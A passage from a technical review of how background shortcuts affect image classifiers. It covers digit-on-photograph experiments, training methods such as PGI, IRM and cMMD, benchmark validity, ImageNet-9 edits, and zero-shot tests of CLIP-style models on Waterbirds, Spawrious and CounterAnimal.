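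These results help to explain why COCO-on-Places misled networks less than COCO-on-Colours did. LeNet began to classify by the digit instead of the background photograph once there were enough photographs to learn, even though the photograph still predicted the label in every training image. The same thresholds don't apply to scenes, though, because 64 canyon pictures share features that 64 unrelated photographs don't, so a network could learn one rule for all the canyons.

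### Larger networks and a different loss

Hidayat repeated the test with two larger networks, WRN-16-1 (16 layers) and WRN-28-1 (28 layers). The table shows the accuracy of single networks on recombined photographs, and the smallest tested $N$ at which that accuracy exceeded 50% and 90%. The cross-entropy figure at $N = 8$ follows from the 33.1-point gap that Hidayat reports between the two losses.

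| Network | Parameters | Loss | Accuracy at $N = 8$ | Above 50% from | Above 90% from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | 62,000 | squared error | 71.3% | $N = 8$ | $N = 32$ |
| LeNet | 62,000 | cross-entropy | about 38% | $N = 16$ | $N = 32$ |
| WRN-16-1 | 175,000 | squared error | 13.0% | $N = 16$ | $N = 64$ |
| WRN-28-1 | 369,000 | squared error | 26.6% | $N = 16$ | $N = 32$ |

Hidayat suggests that a network with more parameters can store more photographs, like a longer lookup table, and so keeps using them at a higher $N$. That fits the comparison with LeNet but not the one between the two larger networks. WRN-28-1 has twice as many parameters as WRN-16-1, yet it did better at $N = 8$ and passed 90% sooner. It is also deeper, and depth increased the bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. Size clearly isn't the only difference that matters. LeNet's architecture differs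 from that of the other two, and all three networks used a learning rate of 1.0, which may have suited some better than others.

At $N = 8$, the choice of loss function mattered nearly as much as the choice of network. It mattered little at the extremes, and at $N = 64$ cross-entropy was 2.7 points better. The thesis doesn't establish why squared error helped in between. Both losses used the same learning rate, so part of the gap may come from how well that rate suited each.

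Hidayat mainly asked whether an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, relies less on the photographs. Averaging helped most at intermediate $N$. With squared error and $N = 8$, an ensemble of eight LeNets scored 88.4%, which was 17.1 points higher than one LeNet (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8). At $N = 4$ the gain was under five points. With cross-entropy, the largest gain at any $N$ was 5.3 points. A larger single network can also outperform an ensemble. At $N = 16$, one WRN-28-1 scored 25.4 points higher than a pair of WRN-16-1 networks with almost as many parameters in total.

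### Recombined and unseen photographs

Unseen photographs lowered accuracy less than recombined ones. At $N = 4$, a single LeNet scored 45.7% on unseen photographs and 37.5% on recombined ones, while the ensemble of eight scored 67.6% and 42.1%. One explanation is that an unseen photograph isn't associated with any particular digit, so the networks make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when averaged. A familiar photograph on the wrong digit would lead most of them to the same wrong answer.

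In *Masking your problems away*, a companion thesis from the same project, Nouwens (2026) also tested LeNet on unseen photographs, but trained it with cross-entropy, a different optimizer and 10 passes through the data instead of 30. Accuracy was 15% with one photograph per digit and about 80% with 32, while Hidayat's networks scored above 90% with 32. The difference can't be traced to any one of these training changes, but it shows that the measured reliance on backgrounds can vary considerably with training details.

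Nouwens also changed the color of the digits. With 32 photographs per digit, black and white digits gave about 80% accuracy on unseen photographs, while magenta digits came close to in-distribution accuracy. Magenta is rare in CIFAR-10 pictures, so those digits stand out more. Accuracy therefore depends on how easily a model can detect the object as well as the background.

### How far the digit experiments reach

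Hidayat's correlation between object and background has no exceptions, while most of the COCO-based sets have some, and even a few can change the result greatly. Hidayat's digits are also far easier to recognize than photographed objects. With harder objects, a network might need many more backgrounds before it stopped relying on the background.

The results for the larger networks are also incomplete, because some of these networks failed to learn the task and Hidayat excluded every result with an in-distribution accuracy below 90%. For WRN-16-1, this removed 25 of the 60 results at $N = 16$, 32 and 64, including half of those at $N = 64$, where the network first passed 90%. The comparison at $N = 8$ is more reliable, since the exclusion removed no results for WRN-16-1 and one of ten for WRN-28-1.

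The recombined test may also have a flaw. At $N = 8$, the ensemble's accuracy was 88.4% and its background-following rate was 16.3%. These add up to more than 100%, which is impossible if every digit appears on another digit's photographs. Perhaps the reassignment left some sets with their own digit, or the two figures come from different runs. If some sets did stay in place, the test was slightly easier than a fully recombined one, but that wouldn't explain a rise from 37.5% to more than 91%.

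### Consequences for designing a dataset

Testing a network at only one value of $N$ can mislead. At $N = 32$, LeNet trained with squared error scores over 90% on recombined photographs and appears to ignore backgrounds. At $N = 4$, the same design and recipe give 37.5%, although the photographs predict the label equally well in both training sets. Comparing networks at a single value can mislead too. At $N = 8$, LeNet looks far more robust than WRN-28-1, but both pass 90% at the same tested value of $N$.

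Whether a dataset exposes a shortcut depends on the variety of the backgrounds, the network and the training recipe together. A good score on COCO-on-Places therefore doesn't guarantee one on COCO-on-Colours, even for the same objects and bias degree. A dataset's description should also include the number of different background photographs for each class. Pasting 640 dogs onto ten pictures of staircases makes a different test from pasting them onto 640 pictures of staircases, although the bias degree and type of scene are the same. Testing at several levels of variety, as Hidayat did, shows where a network starts to use the object.

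## How the choice of backgrounds changes the ranking of training methods

Researchers built most of these datasets to compare training methods, and the methods' ranking depends heavily on the backgrounds. Ahmed and colleagues tried ten methods on COCO-on-Colours. A form of feature matching ranked second when the test colors were new and sixth when the test recombined the training colors.

### Methods that compare groups of images

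Ordinary training (ERM) pools all the images. The methods below first divide them into groups that differ in how well the background predicts the label. $R_e$ is the average loss in group $e$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features that allow one and the same final layer to be the best choice in every group. The exact problem is hard to solve, so researchers use an approximation called IRMv1. It multiplies the network's outputs by a number $\mu$ and penalizes the network if moving $\mu$ away from 1 would lower the loss in any single group:

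$$\sum_e \left[ R_e + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_e(\mu)}{\partial \mu}\Big|_{\mu=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Suppose a network uses only color, which predicts the correct label 90% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. The best level of confidence is higher for the first group than for the second, so no single level suits both. An object cue that is equally reliable in both groups doesn't have this problem.

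Risk extrapolation (REx) directly penalizes unequal losses across environments by adding $\lambda$ times the variance of the $R_e$ to the training loss. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group currently has the higher loss. Reweighting is cruder. It multiplies the loss on every majority image (one with its class's biasing background) by a fixed number below 1.

Feature matching acts on the internal features $f(x)$ that the network computes before its final layer. The version here uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two groups lie:

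$$\Big\| \operatorname{mean}_{\text{group 0}} \varphi(f(x)) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{group 1}} \varphi(f(x)) \Big\|^2$$

The fixed transformation $\varphi$ makes the comparison sensitive to the whole distribution of features, not just its average. Ahmed and colleagues apply the penalty within each class, so that it compares boats with boats, and call this cMMD. They also test class-by-class versions of IRM, REx and Group DRO.

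### Predictive group invariance, step by step

COCO-on-Colours comes as a single training set with no group labels, so a method has to find the groups first. Predictive group invariance (PGI), which Ahmed and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Train the network by ERM for one pass through the data, then pause.
2. For each class, train a small second network that reads an image's features and gives the probability that the image belongs to group 0 or group 1. Its goal is to make the IRMv1 penalty of the paused network as large as possible. If the paused network relies on color, the penalty is largest when one group holds the images that color explains and the other holds the exceptions.
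3. Put each image in its more probable group.
4. Resume training with an added penalty on the difference between the two groups' average predictions, and raise the penalty gradually.

Let $\bar p_c(k)$ be the average probability that the network gives to label $k$ over the majority images of class $c$, and $\bar q_c(k)$ the same average over the minority images. The network then minimizes

$$\ell + \lambda \sum_c \sum_k \bar q_c(k) \ln \frac{\bar q_c(k)}{\bar p_c(k)},$$

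where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The order of the two distributions affects the penalty. Suppose boats on dark green get an average probability of 0.98 for "boat" and boats on other colors get 0.60, with all other labels lumped together. The penalty is 0.90 in the order chosen and would be 0.42 if the distributions were swapped. The chosen order gives a severe penalty when minority images receive probability for labels that get almost none on majority images. This pushes the uncertain minority predictions toward the confident majority ones. The penalty adjusts only the features, not the final layer, so the network can't reduce it by rescaling its outputs.

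A network can satisfy PGI's penalty while still relying on background color, because the penalty compares averages over training images, and no training image shows a biasing color behind the wrong object. For example, the network could recognize boats by dark green in one group and by shape in the other, as long as its predictions for both groups end up confident and correct. This is probably why the timing of the penalty matters. After one pass, predictions for the minority group are still poor, so the penalty can still influence which features the network learns.

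The grouping also uses some background labels, since Ahmed and colleagues tuned the grouping network on 20 validation images per class whose true groups they knew. In preliminary trials, random groups and groups formed by clustering the images' losses gave much worse results.

### The reversal on plain colors

The table gives average accuracy over five runs, with every method tuned on a mixture of recombined and unseen backgrounds. It leaves out the class-by-class versions of IRM, REx and Group DRO.

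| Method | Colors: in-distribution | Colors: unseen | Colors: recombined | Scenes: in-distribution | Scenes: unseen | Scenes: recombined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 90.6% | 26.8% | 1.1% | 81.1% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| IRM | 91.6% | 32.3% | 2.1% | 80.9% | 45.2% | 28.8% |
| REx | 91.7% | 36.6% | 2.7% | 81.6% | 45.4% | 29.6% |
| Group DRO | 43.1% | 41.3% | 43.2% | 76.1% | 43.7% | 31.8% |
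| Reweighting | 42.4% | 47.6% | 49.1% | 81.1% | 45.8% | 30.4% |
| cMMD | 89.9% | 55.0% | 27.4% | 79.6% | 49.4% | 35.9% |
| PGI | 78.2% | 55.6% | 51.6% | 75.0% | 46.1% | 36.3% |

On unseen colors, cMMD and PGI differ by 0.6 points, far less than the variation between runs, but on recombined colors PGI leads by 24 points. A researcher who tested only on unseen colors would choose cMMD, because it lowers in-distribution accuracy by less than one point, while PGI lowers it by 12.

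The two cMMD scores make sense if the network learned the objects about as well as PGI's did but a biasing color could still override them. Feature matching, like PGI, doesn't rule this out, because boats on dark green and boats on other colors can have matching features even if dark green alone is enough to produce the features of a boat. The network would then produce boat features for a zebra on dark green but not for one on an unseen color. It is unclear why PGI suffers less from this.

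Reweighting and Group DRO rank second and third on recombined colors for a different reason. Their scores vary little between tests, as one would expect of networks that ignore color, but are only 41% to 49%. Both methods give more weight to the minority images, which make up a fifth of the training set, and a network that learns mainly from those has few examples of each object. Oddly, reweighting scored about seven points higher on recombined colors than in-distribution, so its network may have treated a class's own color as evidence against that class.

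None of this appears on Coloured MNIST. On recombined colors, cMMD scored 97.9% and PGI 98.5%. Even IRM and REx, which have almost no effect on COCO-on-Colours, raised accuracy from 38.7% to 55.2% and 71.2%, respectively. Digits are so easy to recognize that the network starts using them once a method weakens the color shortcut a little.

### Smaller gains on scenes

The ranking changes again when the same objects appear against scenes instead of colors. On the test with recombined backgrounds, cMMD rises from sixth place to second, within the margin of error of PGI, and it beats PGI on the other two tests. Reweighting, which beat ERM by 48 points on recombined colors, beats it by about one point on recombined scenes.

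The grouping step explains part of this. It barely separated the images on COCO-on-Places, so most methods were working with poor groups. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the true groups instead, PGI rose to 42.7% on recombined scenes and cMMD only to 37.4%, though PGI's in-distribution accuracy fell further, to 70.6%. The ranking on scenes therefore partly reflects how well each method performs with poor groups. The remaining room for improvement is hard to estimate because Ahmed and colleagues trained no reference network on images without the bias.

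Whether PGI's gain on recombined images outweighs its loss on images like the training images depends on how often each kind appears in use. On scenes, PGI has higher overall accuracy than ERM only when more than 46% of the images are recombined. For cMMD, the threshold is 18%. Even on plain colors, where PGI leads by a large margin on the recombined test, cMMD has higher overall accuracy than PGI unless at least about a third of the images are recombined. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that practitioners weigh this trade-off by how often they expect unusual situations.

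### The images used for tuning

Each method has settings to choose, chiefly the strength of its penalty, for which Ahmed and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 100,000. They trained the network with each setting and kept the one that did best on validation images. The choice of backgrounds in those images turned out to matter as much as the choice of method. These are the accuracies on recombined colors in COCO-on-Colours:

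| Validation images | PGI | cMMD | Group DRO | Reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half recombined, half unseen colors | 51.6% | 27.4% | 43.2% | 49.1% |
| Unseen colors only | 38.9% | 27.4% | 43.2% | 39.8% |
| Unseen colors and in-distribution | 38.9% | 27.4% | 5.7% | 10.6% |
| In-distribution only | 2.8% | 10.5% | 0.6% | 4.4% |

PGI ranks first in the first and third rows, third in the second, and behind both cMMD and reweighting in the last. Group DRO goes from being the best method to doing worse than ERM. The training and test images are the same throughout.

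Group DRO collapses in the third row because the validation images include in-distribution ones, which rules out the settings that stop it from using color. Those settings also halve its in-distribution accuracy. PGI keeps most of its gain because the best settings chosen with the same validation images still score 85.8% in-distribution.

The first row is the least realistic. Its validation images put the same colors as the recombined test behind the wrong objects, and someone who had such images could do better by training on them. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose to keep the validation images out of training to study what the methods achieve without them. The last row needs no special images, but no method there scores above the 11% expected from guessing. On COCO-on-Places, the tuning matters less. PGI drops from 36.3% to 31.9% on recombined scenes under each of the other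 three rules, while cMMD stays at 35.9% unless tuning uses only in-distribution images.

### Searching for a subnetwork

Modular risk minimization (MRM) changes the network's structure instead of adding a penalty. Zhang and colleagues found that a network that relies on a shortcut still contains a subnetwork that doesn't. Their probe multiplies each weight by a mask value of 0 or 1 and learns which weights to keep. During the search, continuous random values replace the 0s and 1s so that gradient descent can adjust the mask.

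That first search used images distributed like the test set, so it shows that a good subnetwork exists, but not that biased training images are enough to find it. MRM, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, tries to find one from biased images in three steps. It trains the full network, searches for a mask that keeps the loss low with few weights, and then retrains the surviving weights from their original starting values. The mask can be combined with IRM, REx or Group DRO. They justify removing weights with a linear example in which the shortcut is spread over many input values. In that example, a classifier that uses few inputs does about as well in-distribution as one that uses them all, and better once the shortcut fails.

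Wang and colleagues tested MRM on ColoredObject and SceneObject alongside their own pruning method, SFP. SFP treats an unusually low loss on a training image as a sign that the network probably classified the image by its background. It then penalizes the features that such images activate and removes the parts of the network that respond mainly to those features.

| Training method | ColoredObject: alone | with MRM | with SFP | SceneObject: alone | with MRM | with SFP |
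| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 59.2% | 60.7% | 61.0% | 27.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| IRM | 62.9% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% |
| REx | 64.7% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 37.9% |
| Group DRO | 66.8% | 66.2% | 68.4% | 31.3% | 29.4% | 31.8% |

A network trained without the bias scored 75.8% on ColoredObject and 45.5% on SceneObject. On these two datasets, MRM's effect ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.6. On colored digits, it raised ERM's score from 62.2% to 81.0%. SFP helped in every case, but by less than three points on objects, and Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. The large improvements they emphasize also come from the digits.

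One weakness of SFP is that a low loss can have other causes. For example, a zebra on a random color may have a low loss because zebras are easy to recognize. Ahmed and colleagues got poor results from clustering losses, which also suggests this weakness. They suspect that one consistent cue can't be identified from losses alone.

Group DRO is the best of the unmodified methods on ColoredObject but trails IRM and REx by more than five points on SceneObject. The change of backgrounds may not be the only cause, because the datasets also differ in bias degree. The groups here are the two environments, and the less biased one has a bias degree of 60% in ColoredObject and 70% in SceneObject. Group DRO can at most concentrate on that environment, which still ties most objects to their backgrounds. IRM and REx respond to the difference between the environments, which is 20 points in both datasets.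 In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, Group DRO could shift its weight to a minority group with no bias at all, so the method's task is quite different in the two papers.

Subnetwork searches also depend on training images that contradict the shortcut. *Training Debiased Subnetworks With Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, 2023) stresses the role of these images and gives a theoretical argument that existing searches can fail when the shortcut is strong. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) reports that MRM and other methods fail when the shortcut predicts every training label.

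Their alternative, D-BAT, trains a first model in the usual way and then a second one that must fit the same training images while disagreeing with the first on a set of unlabeled images. With two classes, the second model's added penalty on each unlabeled image is

$$-\ln\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities for classes 0 and 1. If the first model uses the background, the second can disagree with it by using the object. Like background swapping, D-BAT brings in information that the biased training set lacks. Someone must still supply suitable unlabeled images, and picking the better of the two models takes some labeled ones.

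### Transfer risk

Xu and Jaakkola built SceneCOCO to test transfer risk minimization (TRM). TRM asks whether a final layer fitted to one environment also works in another. Let $\Phi$ be the part of the network that computes features and $w_Q$ the best final layer for environment $Q$. The transfer risk is

$$\sum_{Q} \max_{P \neq Q} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(w_Q \circ \Phi)\big].$$

With two environments, the method fits a final layer to each, measures that layer's loss on the other, and adjusts the features to lower both losses. If the features encode the scene, a layer fitted to an environment where 90% of objects appear on the scene paired with their class will rely too heavily on the scene in an environment where only 60% do.

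Xu and Jaakkola prove that a network can come close to the lowest possible IRMv1 loss and still behave like an ERM network on most test images, if the shortcut in those images looks different enough from the shortcut in training. Such a network has a high transfer risk. In one comparison on ten-class colored digits, IRM and ERM both scored 57% and TRM scored 78%. The proof that TRM finds the right feature covers a much narrower case, a linear model with one object feature and one shortcut, and requires that the shortcut's links with the label cancel out across environments. In SceneCOCO, both environments tie a scene to the same class, so the links add up instead of canceling, and the evidence for TRM on that dataset is purely experimental.

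In those experiments, TRM was the most accurate method at most bias degrees. When the second environment was strongly biased, TRM was about as accurate as MLDG and Fish, which favor training steps that help several environments at once. TRM takes about 50% longer per pass than ERM.

In the test that changed only the objects' colors, all seven methods scored within about three points of one another. MLDG came first and TRM third, but the order is mostly noise because the scores have margins of error of about one point either way.

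### Whether benchmarks agree on the best method

The ranking of methods also changes between datasets that researchers use far more often. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Results on Waterbirds and on NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by object and setting, were negatively correlated. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied by similar amounts on both benchmarks, so both could still separate the methods.

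Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- **ERM Failure:** ordinary training does clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative Power:** different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent Validity:** the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

The last requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model by ERM and another with each image weighted inversely to the size of its group, then compare how well they predict the labels of the worst test group:

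$$K = \ln \frac{P(\text{labels of worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of worst group} \mid \text{ERM model})}$$

A high $K$ means the shortcut is a large part of what makes the task hard. On altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose with the strength of the correlation and with noise on the bird, and fell with noise on the background. $K$ therefore reflects both how easy the background is to use and how often it predicts the correct label. Waterbirds has a $K$ of 1.32 and NICO++ has −0.47, which suggests that the two datasets rank training methods differently because NICO++ mostly measures something other than shortcuts.

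ImageNetBG, a version of the ImageNet-9 photographs from Xiao and colleagues, met none of the requirements. ERM did about equally well on all of the dataset's groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. The 22 methods also scored almost alike, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so ImageNetBG failed Discriminative Power. But the margin was small. A set of animal and plant photographs that Bell and colleagues designed to have no usable shortcut passed with 3.0. That set failed only Convergent Validity, which depends on $K$ capturing what makes two benchmarks alike and rests on a handful of comparisons for each benchmark.

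Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to compute $K$ for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. This rule gave the best or joint best result of three selection rules on five of eight datasets, usually by a point or two at most. They could not apply it to a ninth dataset. $K$ would also not have predicted the reversal on COCO-on-Colours, where only the test backgrounds change, unless it was computed separately for each test.

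Their most direct evidence about backgrounds comes from Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes in place of water and land. The two datasets have the same $K$ and the same Convergent Validity score, but the methods ranked differently on them. LISA came first on Waterbirds with 87.0%, just ahead of reweighting with 86.7%, while on Citybirds reweighting scored 90.5% and LISA 88.5%. Choosing a method for Citybirds by its Waterbirds results would have given a score about one point lower than choosing Group DRO, the method with the best average over all the benchmarks. These differences are too small to settle which method is better, but they show that ranking first on one set of backgrounds is little reason to expect the same on another.

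## Tests on photographs and on pretrained models

Most of the results so far come from networks that learned their object classes from composite images. Ordinary photographs show each kind of object in many places that nobody chose according to a rule. Researchers test models trained on such photographs by editing the backgrounds of photographs or by sorting unedited ones by background.

### Editing ImageNet photographs

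ImageNet-9, by Xiao and colleagues, has nine broad classes, including dogs, vehicles, insects and fish, with 450 test photographs of each. The team cut out the objects with an automatic outlining program and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. The table lists the edited versions and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unedited photographs of the nine classes.

| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
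| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | cut out | from an image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | cut out | from an image of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | cut out | from an image of the next class on the list | 71.2% |
| Only-FG | cut out | black | 84.1% |
| No-FG | blacked out along its outline | unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-B | covered by a black rectangle | unchanged | 34.0% |
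| Only-BG-T | covered by strips of the background | unchanged | 43.6% |

Mixed-Rand pairs objects and backgrounds at random, and Mixed-Next uses recombined backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on backgrounds by the gap in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which is 14.3 points here. The gap between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand is 20.7 points, but 6.4 of those points are lost even when an object moves to another background of its own class, so they reflect rough edges and other effects of pasting. Mixed-Same controls for those effects because its images went through the same process.

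The images with objects removed still contain some information about those objects. Blacking out an object along its outline leaves a recognizable silhouette, which probably explains why accuracy was 22 points higher than with a rectangle. Even the rectangle provides a clue, since its size depends on the object's. A network trained only on objects against black, which had therefore learned nothing about scenery, still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing.

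Xiao and colleagues estimate that a network trained on a smaller set of photographs needs the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly. The network classified these images correctly in their original form but failed when the object had a random background. This estimate doesn't use the Mixed-Same control, which moves objects to other backgrounds of the right class. That change alone lowered the same network's accuracy by 12 points, so perhaps a third of the 35% is due to pasting rather than the loss of the right background.

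Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network name the background's class. This worst-case figure grows with the number of backgrounds tried. If every background misled the network on a random 1% of objects, trying 207 would be enough to reach 87.5%. Some backgrounds misled the network much more often than that, and the strongest insect background made it answer "insect" for up to 52% of the other objects. Only about 3% of unedited photographs had a background that led the network to the wrong class although it could recognize the object on a different background.

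More accurate models tended to rely less on backgrounds. Among five networks pretrained on all of ImageNet, the least accurate lost 13.6 points between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, and the most accurate lost 7.8, though the third of the five had the smallest gap, at 6.0 points. The better networks also tended to classify background-only images more accurately, so they still learned about scenery but were better at classifying by the object when the two conflicted. On COCO-on-Colours, by contrast, the training methods with the highest in-distribution accuracy did worst on recombined colors. Color predicted the class almost perfectly in that dataset's training images, while scenery is a much weaker predictor in ImageNet.

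Later models score higher on Mixed-Rand. Rubinstein and colleagues report 91.9% for a large CLIP model, compared with 77.6% for the best of the five networks from 2020. They give no Mixed-Same score, but it can't exceed 100%, so the gap between the two scores is at most 8.1 points. When they cut the object out, enlarged it and put it on gray, CLIP's accuracy rose to 95.2%, but they used the correct label to identify which part of the picture was the object. When the program selected the object without the label, accuracy fell to 88.6%, below the score on the full images.

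### Swapping the background behind the same bird

CLIP and similar models can classify pictures without training on the classes in question, which is called zero-shot classification. The model converts the picture and each class name into lists of numbers, then chooses the name whose list best matches the picture's. This doesn't require fitting the model to a biased training set first, so any reliance on backgrounds comes from its original training on pictures and captions from the web.

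Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three such models on Waterbirds: OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP trained on the public LAION collection, and Google's SigLIP. They made 23,176 composites, four for each of the 5,794 test birds, and kept the bird's position and size fixed. For each bird they measured the margin, which is the score of the class the model originally chose minus the score of the other class. They then compared two kinds of change. In a type swap, a land scene replaces a water scene or the reverse. In the control, another scene of the same type replaces the first. If $d_{\text{swap}}$ and $d_{\text{ctl}}$ are the resulting changes in the margin, their measure is

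$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|d_{\text{swap}}|}{\mathbb{E}\,|d_{\text{ctl}}|}.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the difference between land and water has no effect of its own. The ratio was 1.67 for OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 for the LAION model and 1.39 for SigLIP, with margins of error of about 0.04. Replacing one lake with another therefore moved the margin 60% to 72% as much as replacing a lake with a forest. Without the control, a reader would have attributed all of the movement to the difference between land and water. Any new scene also changes the light, the clutter around the bird and the contrast along its edge, and all of these affect a model's scores.

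The ratio may still understate the shortcut, because some lakes look more typical than others, so part of the change in the control could also come from the background cue. The direction of the changes is clearer evidence. Moving birds to the background that matches their class raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons of models, prompts and groups, and moving them away from it lowered accuracy in all 12.

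Sahoo and colleagues caution that differences between scenes and traces of compositing limit any causal conclusion. The control also has pasted edges, so the edges matter only if they look different on land and on water. They could look different, because a leftover rim of pond water around a duck blends into a lake but stands out in a forest.

Backgrounds also affected confidence when the answer was right. Among correctly classified birds, a bird on its usual background had a larger margin than one on the other background in 67% to 72% of random pairs. When a system answered only above a confidence threshold, set to accept about 80% of the images, the acceptance rate for the group with the lowest rate was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate.

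Sahoo and colleagues reduced that difference to between 4 and 6 points by measuring confidence with the top class's score instead of the margin, but the error rate among the accepted images rose by about two points. They then repeated the test on NICO++, a set of real photographs of 60 kinds of objects in six settings: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. There the new measure changed the unevenness by at most 4.3 points and raised the error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. All the categories in NICO++ share the same six settings, so the setting is a weaker clue to the class than a lake is in Waterbirds.

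### How class names change zero-shot scores

Roder and Schweighofer ran three large pretrained models on the Waterbirds test images without training them for the task. The methods reach their answers in different ways.

| Model | How it chose an answer | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | best match among the bare class names | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| SAM 3, which outlines objects named in a prompt | the class whose outline covered the largest area | 64.1% | 38.0% |
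| Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures | a question with an instruction to ignore the background | 86.5% | 70.6% |

All three had lower worst-group accuracy than a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, which scored 74.9%. Guessing between two classes gives about 50%, so something systematically pushed CLIP and SAM 3 toward the wrong answer in at least one group. The background could explain this, but so could the class names. Few people would use the word "landbird" in a caption, and a model that chose "waterbird" for every picture would have a worst-group accuracy of 0% without using the background.

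Sahoo and colleagues measured how much the class names matter by classifying the same images as "waterbird" or "landbird" in two ways. They first used the names of 200 bird species and combined the scores into the two classes, then used just the two class names. The error rates in the table come from runs in which each model gave a prediction for about 90% of the images.

| Model | Accuracy with species names | Accuracy with two class names | Worst-group error with species names | Worst-group error with two class names |
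| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI CLIP | 84.5% | 70.6% | 30.6% | 57.2% |
| LAION CLIP | 86.7% | 61.6% | 30.0% | 73.0% |
| SigLIP | 93.8% | 81.4% | 6.7% | 51.2% |

The model processes the picture identically in both runs, so the whole difference comes from the text. SigLIP got at least 93% of its answers right in every group with species names, but with the two general names it got about half wrong in one group. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that SigLIP can't recognize a waterbird on land.

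Weak names and background reliance partly overlap as explanations, though. The word "waterbird" contains "water" and probably appears in captions for many pictures of lakes, so it may match water as well as birds. The two general names produced the highest swap ratio that Sahoo and colleagues found, 1.93. With these names, the background does influence the answer, but a better prompt would remove much of the effect without changing the part of the model that processes pictures.

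The same problem occurs outside Waterbirds. *From What to How* (2025) looked for features inside CLIP models that had an unexpectedly strong influence on confident predictions, and found more than 220 failures. Some came from misleading visual cues, others from ambiguous names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. CLIP handled misleading visual cues better than simple linear classifiers, but was much worse with ambiguous names and with text in the picture.

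The prompt probably explains some of the disagreement between published CLIP scores too. Rubinstein and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% on Waterbirds for CLIP, 52 points above the figure from Roder and Schweighofer. Roder and Schweighofer used a larger CLIP model, so size alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The training data also differ, and general names hurt LAION's CLIP the most in the comparison above.

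Roder and Schweighofer also found that Qwen3-VL performed significantly worse when the prompt did not tell it to ignore the background. Its 70.6% result therefore measures what the model can do when the user already knows about the shortcut and names it in the prompt.

### Generated scenes in Spawrious

Spawrious avoids both pasting and obscure class names. An image generator drew four dog breeds (bulldog, corgi, dachshund and labrador) in six settings, including desert, jungle and snow. The generator draws the dog and the scene together, so there is no cut edge and the lighting usually fits. This method gives somewhat less control than compositing, which can place exactly the same dog in two scenes, because the generator may draw a labrador in the snow differently from one on a beach.

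Three versions of the dataset give each breed its own background in 90% of its training images and use one background shared by all breeds in the rest. The test assigns each breed's own background to a different breed. In the other three versions, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two breeds share another pair, and the test swaps the pairs. A training background in these versions narrows the choice to two breeds but doesn't identify which one. Each group of three has an easy, a medium and a hard version, although the original paper and its code assign these labels differently for the shared-pair versions.

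Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the particular combinations used. Roder and Schweighofer's ordinarily trained networks had worst-group accuracies of 89.1%, 34.5% and 71.7% on the three versions with the 90% rule, even though each version had the same share of exceptions.

CLIP did well on Spawrious without training on it. Its worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4% across the six versions, and on three of them it beat every method trained on the data. SAM 3 ranged from 51.2% to 64.0%, and Qwen3-VL from 72.8% to 85.7%. Roder and Schweighofer attribute CLIP's result to the web having many dog pictures in which breeds aren't strongly linked to places. It probably also helps that people write breed names such as "corgi" in captions. CLIP's failure on Waterbirds therefore doesn't mean that it relies on backgrounds in general.

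### CounterAnimal and the dispute over it

Web-trained models may have shortcuts that ImageNet models lack, and older tests would miss them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal (which some papers call CounterAnimals) to find such shortcuts in unedited photographs:

1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife, and removed unclear or mislabeled ones.
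2. They labeled each photograph by its background, such as snow, grass, water or sky.
3. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds.
4. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group.

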